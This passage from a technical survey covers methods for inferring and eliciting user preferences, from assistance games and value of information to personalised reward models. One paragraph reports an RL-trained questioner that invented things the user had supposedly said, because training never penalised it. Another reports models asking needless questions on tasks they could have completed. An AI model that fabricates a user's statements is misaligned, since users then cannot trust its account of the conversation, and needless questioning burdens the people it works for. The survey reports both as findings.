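Some methods also allow for false beliefs. A user who values speed might take the bus because they wrongly believe that taxis always get stuck in traffic. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as comparing two stretches of behaviour by adding the reward within each stretch to the value they expect afterwards. Their expectations may be wrong, but if both stretches end in the same situation, the expected values cancel out and the choice depends only on the rewards within the stretches. In a test with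 two simulated people who held different beliefs, the method recovered the reward function they shared. It still relies on the noisy-choice formula, so it corrects for mistaken beliefs but not for every kind of irrationality.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

Someone who finishes a bowl of crisps at a party may hope the host won't refill it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example to explain why people can spend hours on a website and regret it. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a considered self, which thinks ahead.

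The user sees a stream of items, such as short videos. Each is worth v to the considered self until it has had enough, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the item also triggers an impulse to see the next one, whether or not the considered self wants to. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

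Items seen = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

Net benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - W × p/(1 - p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants, and the second covers the rest, when the user stays only on impulse.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the considered self wants five items on average.

| p (strength of impulse) | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
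| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the considered self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away. A company that watches only usage would see it climb almost to ten items and then suddenly fall to zero, which the paper compares to going "cold turkey".

Better content can also lengthen visits. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user sees eight items and gains a net benefit of 8. Eight items with p = 0.75 give only 2. The company therefore cannot tell from the length of a visit which kind of content it has.

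Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting other evidence. A company can survey users on whether longer visits leave them more satisfied, or check whether they come back. It can also insert a break, which gives users a chance to think about whether to stay. If many leave then, impulse was probably keeping them there.

The model is purely theoretical and leaves out the possibility that the platform changes what people want. It also treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and observing the user could not establish it.

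### Assistance games

So far, the person has acted as if no system were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the system as partners in what later work calls an assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's preferences θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over its possible values and updates this prior as the human acts. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from someone's morning coffee routine would try to get coffee for itself, whereas the robot in this game tries to get coffee for the human.

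The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 - θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ becomes 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

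How the robot should interpret an action therefore depends on the human's whole strategy. Choosing one of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human ignores the robot, but between about 0.45 and 0.55 if the human teaches optimally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games, since the robot cannot update its beliefs without assuming a strategy for the human.

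If that assumption is wrong, the robot can serve the human badly even though they share a reward. Suppose θ is 0.9 but the human has run out of wire for paperclips and can only make staples. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 9, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. As in the example of the missing taxi, the mistake is to read a lack of options as a preference, but here a robot also acts on it.

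Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested how rational a robot should assume its simulated human teacher to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. It learned nothing when it assumed the human acted randomly, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that made the same route optimal.

These early games were tiny. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible designs. Only the human player knows which design to build. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the rewards, then plans with those predictions. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

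With a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that these results depend on an accurate model of how people play. The best assistants came from models that combined imitating human players with planning ahead.

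Preferences about houses are easier to infer than most in one respect, because the robot's list includes every possible design from the start. The assistant in the bus example considers only cheapness and speed. After the user, who is afraid of taxis, takes the bus five times, the assistant is 99.995% sure that they want to save money. It then has almost no reason to ask, and it can't infer the fear from further rides because the fear was never among its hypotheses.

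## Choosing which questions to ask, and when to ask

The assistant in the bus example could ask its user whether they would pay more to arrive sooner. But after five bus rides, it is so sure of the answer that it books the slow coach without asking. To choose questions well, a system has to work out what it might learn from each answer and how that would change what it does.

### A decision problem with a hidden state

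*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to model a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's preferences. At each step, the system either asks a question or makes its final decision, such as booking a ticket. Answering a question takes the user time and effort but doesn't change their preferences. The system uses the answer, which may be mistaken, to update its probabilities about what the user prefers. The reward for the final decision is the value of its outcome to the user.

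Suppose the assistant must book either a cheaper coach or a faster train. The right choice for this user is worth 2 and the wrong one 0. Asking the user subtracts 0.1, and the answer is accurate 97% of the time. After one bus ride, the assistant is 88% sure that the user values cheapness, so booking the coach has an expected value of 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Asking first and following the answer is worth 0.97 × 2 - 0.1 = 1.84, so the assistant should ask. After a second ride it is 98% sure, and booking the coach immediately is worth 1.96. Asking is now useless even without the 0.1 penalty, because if the user answered "speed", the assistant would still think it more likely that the user valued cheapness and had answered wrongly.

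A question's value of information is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now. In this example it is 0.18 after one ride and 0 after two. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000) proposed asking the question with the highest value of information, and stopping once the expected loss from deciding immediately falls below a set threshold.

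Boutilier constructed a case in which evaluating questions one at a time fails. Six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which two the user prefers. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or take a safe option worth about 0.75.

If the system learns that the user likes a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible. Betting on one of them is worth 0.725 on average, less than the safe option's 0.75. If it learns that the user dislikes the outcome, four pairs remain and any bet is worse. No single answer changes the decision, so each question on its own has a value of 0, and the system takes the safe option without asking. Yet three well-chosen questions, if the user answers them correctly, always identify the pair. Asking them would reduce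 the total reward by 0.06, at 0.02 per question, but raise the value of the decision from 0.75 to 0.95.

Taking later questions into account requires far more computation. On a small problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program took more than three hours to prepare, but it could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Because its estimates were rough, it sometimes went in loops or asked pointless questions. The tests used artificial problems and no real users.

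The system might ask whether someone would rather have the coach for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the best possible trip and a 30% chance of the worst. A person who chooses the coach values it at 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 (the worst trip) to 1 (the best). Answers like this measure how much an outcome matters to someone, which the comparisons used in RLHF do not record. Boutilier acknowledges that people find it very hard to assess their preferences in this way.

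### Uncertainty sampling and information gain

Calculating the value of information requires a list of the possible final decisions and what each is worth. A chatbot that could write any number of answers has no such list, so many systems score questions by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance of happening has 0.47 bits, and a certain event has 0.

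Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Information gain instead measures what the answer would reveal about the user:

Information gain = entropy of the user's type now - average entropy of the user's type after the answer

Suppose a new user is equally likely to prefer detail or brevity. Question A is whether they want to see the reasoning behind an answer, and question B is whether they enjoy long podcasts.

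| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer matches the user's type | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the type after the answer | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

Uncertainty sampling scores A and B equally, because the answer to each is as unpredictable as a coin toss. It would give the same score to an irrelevant question, such as whether the user's house number is odd. Information gain is much higher for A. Some personalised reward models, including VPL and PReF, use similar scores to choose which pairs of responses a new user compares.

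A question can yield more information than another but be less useful. After two bus rides, asking the user about time and money would still yield about 0.08 bits, but no answer would change the booking. Question B yields only 0.03 bits, but it raises the chance of picking the right style for a new user from 50% to 60%.

### Telling a chatbot to ask

Developers can also skip these calculations and instruct a language model to find out what the user wants. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models this way on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Language models wrote 100 personas and gave each one problem-specific preferences, such as plain language or reassurance, weighted by importance. A simulated user then answered the tested model's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

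Another language model rated how well the final answer matched each preference, from 0 to 5, and the alignment score is the weighted average of these ratings. If plain language has a weight of 0.7 and a rating of 5, and reassurance has a weight of 0.3 and a rating of 2, the score is 4.1. Each model answered once with no information about the user, once after asking up to five questions, and once with the full list of preferences. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the answer written without user information gets 0 and the answer written with the full list gets 100.

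In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), answers written after the model asked questions scored below 0 on average, meaning they served the user worse than answers with no attempt at personalisation. The highest score in any combination was about 40, so even the best questioning achieved less than half of the possible benefit.

One likely reason is that the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, although they could ask five. Models that asked more tended to do better. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more helped with social reasoning and made alignment worse in mathematics and science.

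Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% when they had the full list and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss came from adapting the answer, since accuracy fell even when the models had the list and didn't need to ask anything. For example, a model that normally solves a problem with calculus may get it wrong when it has to avoid calculus for a beginner. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

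### Learning which preferences go together

People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so a system that uses this pattern can learn about both preferences from one answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called CAPE on this idea and tested it on four of the *PrefDisco* problem sets.

CAPE first uses the complete preference profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences go together. For each new user, it chooses one of 15 possible preferences to ask about, updates its estimates of all the others, and chooses again. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. CAPE needs no further training for the new user.

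One version assumes that users fall into types, and updates their probabilities in the same way as for Ana and Ben:

P(type given the answers) is proportional to P(type) × P(first answer given type) × P(second answer given type) × ...

A system can learn about a preference from a question that doesn't mention it. In the last example, if 80% of people who like detail want worked examples, compared with 30% of those who like brevity, a new user has a 55% chance of wanting them before any questions. If the user answers yes to question A, they are 90% likely to be the type that likes detail, and the chance that they want worked examples rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%.

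The version that worked best predicts each preference as a weighted sum of the user's answers about the other 14, without using types. This takes 29 numbers per preference, or about 12,000 for the roughly 400 preferences in the four problem sets. In one example, a user who strongly disliked a conversational tone next got a question about formal definitions, while a user who liked it got one about humour.

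Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions. The table shows how far each method closed the gap between a generic answer and one written with the full profile, averaged over the four problem sets.

| Method | Questions asked | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to ask | 5 | 25% |
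| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

CAPE and the trained questioner both learned from complete profiles, but CAPE was trained on every preference in each profile, while the questioner received only a score for the final answer, which doesn't show which of the five questions had helped. There are 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, whereas CAPE has to learn the relationships between only 105 pairs of preferences. The trained questioner settled on a fixed routine. For one medical problem, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything most of them cared about. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same sequence.

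The method in the third row of the table, which asks no questions and uses the average preferences of earlier users, beat the trained questioner on three of the four problem sets and came within about five points of CAPE overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what people tend to want for a given problem. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues supported the same conclusion with real people.

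The choice of questions made even less difference. Random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection method on a five-point scale, and uncertainty sampling and information gain were about equally good. In a separate analysis, choosing questions carefully saved about one question in six. Selection probably matters little because CAPE learns something about the whole profile from almost any answer. It should matter more when most of the available questions are like question B.

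All the users were simulated, and a language model judged the answers. Language models also wrote the profiles, so the patterns CAPE learned partly reflect how those models combined preferences. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be less consistent.

A questioner can also learn bad habits from simulated users. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a language model with a cooperative simulated user that added a sentence or two to its answers. The model began to claim that the user had said things it hadn't. It opened one conversation with "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", when the user had mentioned no such thing, and started its other four questions in a similar way. The conversation didn't touch on either of the user's actual preferences. The simulated user never objected, as a real person probably would have, and the reward depended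 on the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged the inventions.

### Starting without earlier users

CAPE needs profiles from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge instead. The model reads a description of a choice and whatever is known about the person, then estimates the trade-offs that person would make, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour.

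If the language model's estimate is 30 francs per hour, a minute is worth half a franc, so a train that takes 20 minutes longer has to be 10 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. The method turns such estimates into starting rewards for the noisy-choice formula, then updates those rewards as the person makes real choices. Asking for amounts of money gives the language model a familiar scale, since the rewards in the formula have no natural unit.

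The researchers tested the method on real people's choices, using 100 people from each of seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Most of these were choices in surveys, but one dataset recorded actual trips in London. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformative prior. On the London trips, accuracy rose from 22% to 62%. Random guessing among the four ways to travel would score 25%, and a model fitted to other Londoners' trips reached 78%.

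Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a company would have to survey to do as well as the method. It would take between about 6 and 40 respondents when performance was judged by the probabilities assigned to people's choices, but about six at most, except for beer, when it was judged by how often the top prediction was right. On three datasets, a single observed choice eliminated the method's advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior. A language model's prior is therefore most useful for the first few users of a new service, and for their first few choices.

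Most of the benefit came from the model's information about the type of choice, such as how people generally value time. Details about the person added comparatively little, and on US car purchases the method was more accurate without them (56.5% against 52.3%).

When the researchers asked the language model for a plausible range for each estimate, its ranges were also far too narrow. They had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the system could learn properly from people's choices, so they set the uncertainty themselves. A system with an overconfident prior, like the assistant after too many bus rides, underestimates the value of asking questions.

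### Open-ended questions

An open-ended question such as "Why do you usually take the bus?" might reveal that someone is afraid of taxis. CAPE and a prior over cheapness and speed would both miss this fear, because it is not on the list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, in which a language model asks a person free-form questions and uses the transcript to guide later decisions. In tests with human users, this sometimes captured preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than alternatives such as having people label examples or write a prompt. GATE used simple prompting to generate its questions, whereas *STaR-GATE* (2024) fine-tuned a language model to ask useful ones.

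Storing preferences as a transcript is awkward because the model has to reinterpret it for every decision. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) had a language model turn the conversation into a short list of rules. Their system, CLIPR, looks through examples of the requests it will handle, finds differences between the options that the conversation has not yet settled, and asks the user about them. It then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. When the acceptance rate drops unusually far below its past average, CLIPR may ask another question. It keeps a revised rule only if that rule does at least as well as the old one on earlier decisions.

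CLIPR chose the preferred option more often than GATE on all three sets of ambiguous requests, with accuracies of 83%, 48% and 67% against 64%, 34% and 60%. Those tests used recorded preferences instead of live users. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR also outperformed the alternatives, and participants said it took less effort than a method that needed continual feedback.

An excerpt from that study shows how a rule can change the meaning of the answer it is based on. The system asked one participant whether they liked drinks with a meal to be cold or hot, and they said always cold. The resulting rule was to serve all drinks cold, with no mention of meals. The participant also wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which became a rule against caffeine after lunch. These small errors are the same kind of overgeneralisation that Zhang, Liu and August found. The user can at least correct a written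 rule.

A system can also use free-form answers to update its probabilities about what a user prefers. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) does this for investment advice. A language model reads a remark such as "I love volatility" and scores what it implies about each preference on the system's list, such as tolerance for risk. The system then updates its probabilities as it would after a multiple-choice answer. It also compares different kinds of question by their expected information gain, such as a choice between two portfolios and a question about whether the user has any firm rules.

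GUIDE can add a new preference to its list during a conversation. The travel assistant would have needed this ability to discover the fear of taxis. The new preference must correspond to a measurable feature of the options, so the travel assistant would still need to know which trips involve a taxi. Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE only on simulated investors. They found that it made better early recommendations than previous methods, but its mix of question types made later recommendations less stable.

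### When no answer would change the decision

A system that notices a gap in its knowledge may still have no reason to ask. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether it cares more about light or quiet. If the same flat is best either way, the system can go ahead. If no flat fits the group's budget, the answer won't help, and the system should suggest changing the budget or another requirement.

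Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act*, tested recent language models on 4,320 problems of this kind, half of which the model could solve without asking. GPT-6-Astra made the wrong decision or gave an unreadable answer in 321 cases, 303 of them on problems where it should simply have acted. Claude-5-Sonnet did so in 551 cases, 468 of them on such problems. Both models were good at recognising when they needed to ask or propose a change, but much worse at recognising when they could just act.

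The older models in *PrefDisco* had the opposite fault and asked too little, but the tasks are hard to compare because the newer problems are puzzles with exact solutions, involve no users, and state every possible preference in the prompt. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On another set of paired problems, where one problem in each pair required intervention and the other did not, GPT-6-Astra got both right in 77% of pairs. That rose to 98% when the prompt spelled out what each type of response had to contain. Some needless questions may therefore come from unclear instructions about the form of the answer.

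### Questions that pay off over many tasks

An assistant that books someone's travel for years can use the answer to one question many times. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference. Asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. A system that considers only the current booking calculates a net loss of 0.10 and doesn't ask. It makes the same calculation for every later flight, so it never learns the preference. Over four flights the answer would be worth 0.20, more than the penalty for asking. Boutilier's ring showed that whether a question is worthwhile can depend on later questions, and it can also depend on later tasks.

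Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, values a question over all the tasks it expects to come:

Value of asking = expected total gain over future tasks - λ × cost of asking - β × disclosure risk

The cost of asking covers the user's effort and applies even if the user refuses to answer. Disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the information is, and counts only if the user reveals it. The settings λ and β weight the two costs. If the seat preference also carried a weighted disclosure cost of 0.10, four flights would no longer be enough to justify the question, and six would be needed.

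The method estimates the gain from a question by calculating, on sample tasks of each type, how much the answer would improve the system's choice, then multiplying by the expected number of such tasks. The system asks the questions with the highest net value relative to the burden of asking them, up to a limit for each interaction. It recalculates after every answer to avoid counting the value of overlapping information twice, such as a preferred cabin class and a preferred seat.

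Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic users with 27 attributes each, about half of them initially hidden. Over 20 tasks, they identified 198 preferences that were worth asking about, although no single task justified the question. These made up 34.4% of all the missing preferences that were worth asking about and within the limit on questions. Active Preference Acquisition obtained 80.3% of the 198, while a method that considered only the current task obtained 5.1%.

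The effect on users was smaller than those percentages suggest. The table gives average results for all 180 test users over ten tasks. Total benefit is the sum of the task scores, each between 0 and 1. The last column shows this total minus the costs of asking and disclosure.

| Method | Questions per user | Total benefit | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
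| Consider only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Plan with full knowledge of the user and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything did worse than never asking. The extra questions improved the bookings by a total of 0.97, but the penalties for asking them came to 2.35. That result depends on the penalties the researchers chose. If the penalties had been a little over 40% as high and the answers the same, asking about everything would have matched never asking. Only real users could show how much a question bothers someone.

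The difference between Active Preference Acquisition and considering only the current task was 0.09, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among users with at least one preference worth asking about only if it would be used repeatedly, Active Preference Acquisition had a statistically significant advantage of 0.26 over 20 tasks. As one would expect, it had no advantage when there was only one task.

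The last row of the table shows that obtaining more preferences is not always better. The planner with full knowledge acquired only 44.9% of the 198 preferences and still gained more from them, because it skipped those that were not worth asking that user about. Active Preference Acquisition asked too many questions by comparison. Its forecasts of future tasks may not have helped, since assuming every type of task was equally likely worked just as well.

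The same planner never asked about any of these preferences before the first task that used them. It waited whenever waiting and asking early were equally good, so asking early was never better. An assistant can therefore wait to ask about seats until the user first books a flight, as long as it considers the answer's value for later flights when deciding whether to ask. Waiting also lets the user see why the assistant is asking.

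Including disclosure risk changed which questions the system asked. Without it, the average risk from disclosures rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while total benefit changed by only 0.007. But the designers had assigned each attribute's sensitivity in advance, and the simulated users refused every question about the most sensitive ones. Real people differ in what they consider private, and some may answer a question they would rather not have been asked.

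Each of these calculations treats a benefit to the user as a benefit to the system. Boutilier noted that a system could instead use what it learns to predict a customer's purchases and increase its own profit. The customer might then have a reason to conceal their preferences, and the most valuable question for the system could be one the customer would be better off not answering.

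## Reward models that adapt to a user's past comparisons

Researchers train one reward model on many people's comparisons, then use a new user's few choices to adjust its scores. Fitting a separate model to one user's eight comparisons, for example, would not work. A neural network has millions of weights, the numbers set by training, so it can fit eight comparisons perfectly without learning anything that helps it score a new answer to a new question. Researchers can encode the user's choices as a short list of numbers, include them in the text the shared model reads, or use them to adjust a small part of its weights.

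### Encoding a user as a vector

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the shared reward r(s) with r(s, z), where s is a prompt with a response (or a robot's situation) and z is a user vector that represents one person. The Bradley-Terry model then uses the difference r(A, z) - r(B, z) to predict whether that person will choose response A or B.

A second network, the encoder, estimates z from the user's comparisons. A language model first turns each prompt and response into numbers. The encoder then processes each compared pair together with the user's choice, combines the results, and outputs a mean and a variance for every number in z. These means and variances define a distribution over z, q(z | comparisons), which is the model's posterior for that user.

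Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise:

average of log P(user's choice, given z) - λ × KL(q(z | comparisons), p(z))

The first term is high when a vector computed from some of a person's comparisons helps to predict that person's other choices. The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, p(z). The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each user an arbitrary vector that fits only the training data. The method needs no demographic information, only training data that shows which comparisons came from the same person.

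To test VPL on language, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They constructed two users from the scores, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. They then removed every pair on which the two agreed or had no clear preference, which left a dataset of about 4,000 pairs called UF-P-2. A shared reward function should be right about half the time on this dataset, because the two users disagree on every pair. It was right 49.84% of the time, compared with 74.75% for VPL, which received eight comparisons from the user.

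The encoder's task was fairly easy, since it only had to identify which of two users had made the choices. With four constructed users, VPL's accuracy was 61.49%, compared with 53.48% for a shared reward function. Some of the remaining errors probably come from judging the responses rather than identifying the user, because an ordinary reward model trained for just one of the constructed users reached only 77%. The researchers set λ to 0 in the UltraFeedback experiments, so the penalty did not contribute to the 74.75% result.

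### Why comparisons do not fix the scale of rewards

Suppose Ana always picks the longer of two answers. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for a short, medium and long answer fit her choices well. Rewards of 0, 20 and 40 fit slightly better, because they give those choices a probability very close to 1. Eight comparisons cannot show which scale is right. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced rewards on vastly different scales.

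The scale of a user's rewards does not matter for predicting their choices, because a larger scale leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It becomes a problem when developers train one policy for everyone, because a user whose rewards go up to 40 then affects training much more than one whose rewards go up to 4.

VPL deals with this by replacing each reward with the model's average predicted probability that the user would prefer that response to others in a sample. All the rewards then lie between 0 and 1. If the sample consists of the other two answers, the rescaled rewards are nearly the same in both cases.

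| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rewards | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After rescaling | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Larger rewards | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| After rescaling | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The rescaled reward is a Borda count, like the one ordinary RLHF follows when people disagree, but it summarises one person's predicted choices instead of a whole population's. In a simulated maze, the rescaled rewards produced a more successful policy than the raw ones. Rescaling does not make two people's rewards fully comparable, because it still cannot separate the strength of a person's preference from the consistency of their choices.

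### One policy for many user vectors

The policy also takes z as an input. During training, the system draws a random z from the prior, uses r(s, z) to score stored examples of behaviour, and trains the policy to get high scores for that z. Over many draws, the policy learns a range of behaviours. When a new user arrives, the encoder computes their z from a few comparisons, and the policy acts on it with no further training.

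Poddar and colleagues tested this only with simulated users on simulated control tasks, such as steering to the user's preferred spot in a maze or putting a bowl where the user wants it. In the maze, a policy trained on a shared reward learned to go to one goal even for users who wanted another, while VPL's policy usually reached the goal the user wanted. The language experiments trained only reward models, so they do not show whether a chatbot trained with such a model would write better answers for each user.

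In the control tasks, choosing a new user's comparisons by information gain took half as many questions as random selection to reach the same performance. The system searches for the best set of questions once, after training. Unlike CAPE, it then asks every new user the same questions.

### Posterior collapse

An encoder can also fail by giving every user nearly the same vector, which is called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026) found this in VPL, and their paper, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests how it happens. Early in training, the vectors contain little useful information, while the prompt and response contain a lot, so the reward model learns to rely on the text and ignore z. Better vectors then no longer improve its predictions, and the easiest way to increase the training objective is to eliminate the penalty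 by giving every user the prior, which leaves all users with the same reward function.

Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of the vector's numbers that vary noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, a dataset with four constructed users, this share was 0% for VPL at every penalty strength they tried. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL was 57.1% accurate, about the same as a shared reward function (57.4%).

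Their remedy began with an experiment on VPL. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite tastes. The swap reversed the signs of the means in the user vector and left the variances almost unchanged when the encoder was working, but changed neither when the encoder had collapsed.

Swap-guided preference learning adds a penalty that encourages the working pattern:

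½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 - cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the list of means and ℓ is the list of logarithms of the variances. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part adds a penalty of 1 if the encoder gives Ana and her fictitious opposite the same means, and no penalty if it gives them opposite means. The second part keeps the variances similar, and η sets its weight.

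The full method also allows the posterior to take more complex shapes than a bell curve and lets the reward model vary how strongly the user vector affects a score. On UF-P-4, the method raised accuracy from 57.1% to 62.2%, and 96% of the numbers in the vector varied between users. The more flexible posterior alone reached 59.1%, and adding the swap penalty raised this to 62.1%, so these two changes account for nearly all of the improvement.

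Preventing collapse does not guarantee useful vectors. With two constructed users and a well-chosen penalty strength, 91% of the numbers in VPL's vectors varied, yet its accuracy was 62.7%, against 62.6% for a shared reward function. Swap-guided learning reached only 63.7%. (These figures are not comparable with the 74.75% that Poddar and colleagues reported. A shared reward function could not reach 62.6% if two equally common users disagreed on every pair, so this version of the dataset must include pairs on which they agree.)

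### Past comparisons in the prompt

Developers can put a user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's prompt instead of compressing the user into a vector. The model reads several earlier questions, each with one response labelled "chosen" and one labelled "rejected", and then scores a new response. Using examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights is called in-context learning.

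In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models that adapt to a user's past comparisons use the labels showing which response the user preferred. They trained two small language models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, on three datasets of simulated users. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of a user's past comparisons without changing the text. They kept only the cases in which every simulated user who fitted the new labels would reverse the original preference between the two responses to a new question. A model that had predicted correctly before the swap should therefore have changed its prediction every time. On average, 85.95% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same.

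These models would usually make the same prediction whether the labels in Ana's history showed her choosing long answers or rejecting them, so their correct predictions mostly did not depend on which responses she had preferred.

The models did make some use of the past comparisons. On UF-P-2, adding them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new questions was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. These details can help a model memorise the right answers for the training data, but they do not help with new questions. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. The share of predictions that changed rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

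Larger models might use the labels better, and the test did not involve real people. The test is still a useful check for any personalised reward model, because accuracy alone does not show whether a correct prediction came from the user's preferences.

### Choices without their strength

A model that reads the labels correctly may still misjudge how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses this problem in a very simple in-context model, which averages a user's past choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers learned in training.

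Suppose each choice counts as +1 if the user picks the more detailed answer and -1 if they pick the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user's average score approaches 1 as the reward gap between the answers grows, so strong and very strong preferences produce similar averages. If most people in the training data have a gap of 1, multiplying their average score by about 2.2 gives the correct gap, but the same multiplier underestimates the gap for anyone with a stronger preference.

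| True reward gap | Average choice | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.1 |

This can lead to wrong predictions when preferences conflict. If detail is worth 4 to someone and a friendly tone is worth 3, they will usually choose a detailed answer over a friendly one. A model that estimates the value of detail at 2.1 and the value of tone at about 3 would predict the opposite.

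Sun and colleagues say it is fundamentally impossible to adapt to unseen users from choices alone, but their proof covers only this simple model. The averages in the table all differ, so a model that could learn the curve relating them to the true gaps could recover the gaps from enough choices. With only a few choices, the averages for strong preferences would be hard to tell apart.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence for one option or the other accumulates until it reaches a threshold. With suitable units, this gives:

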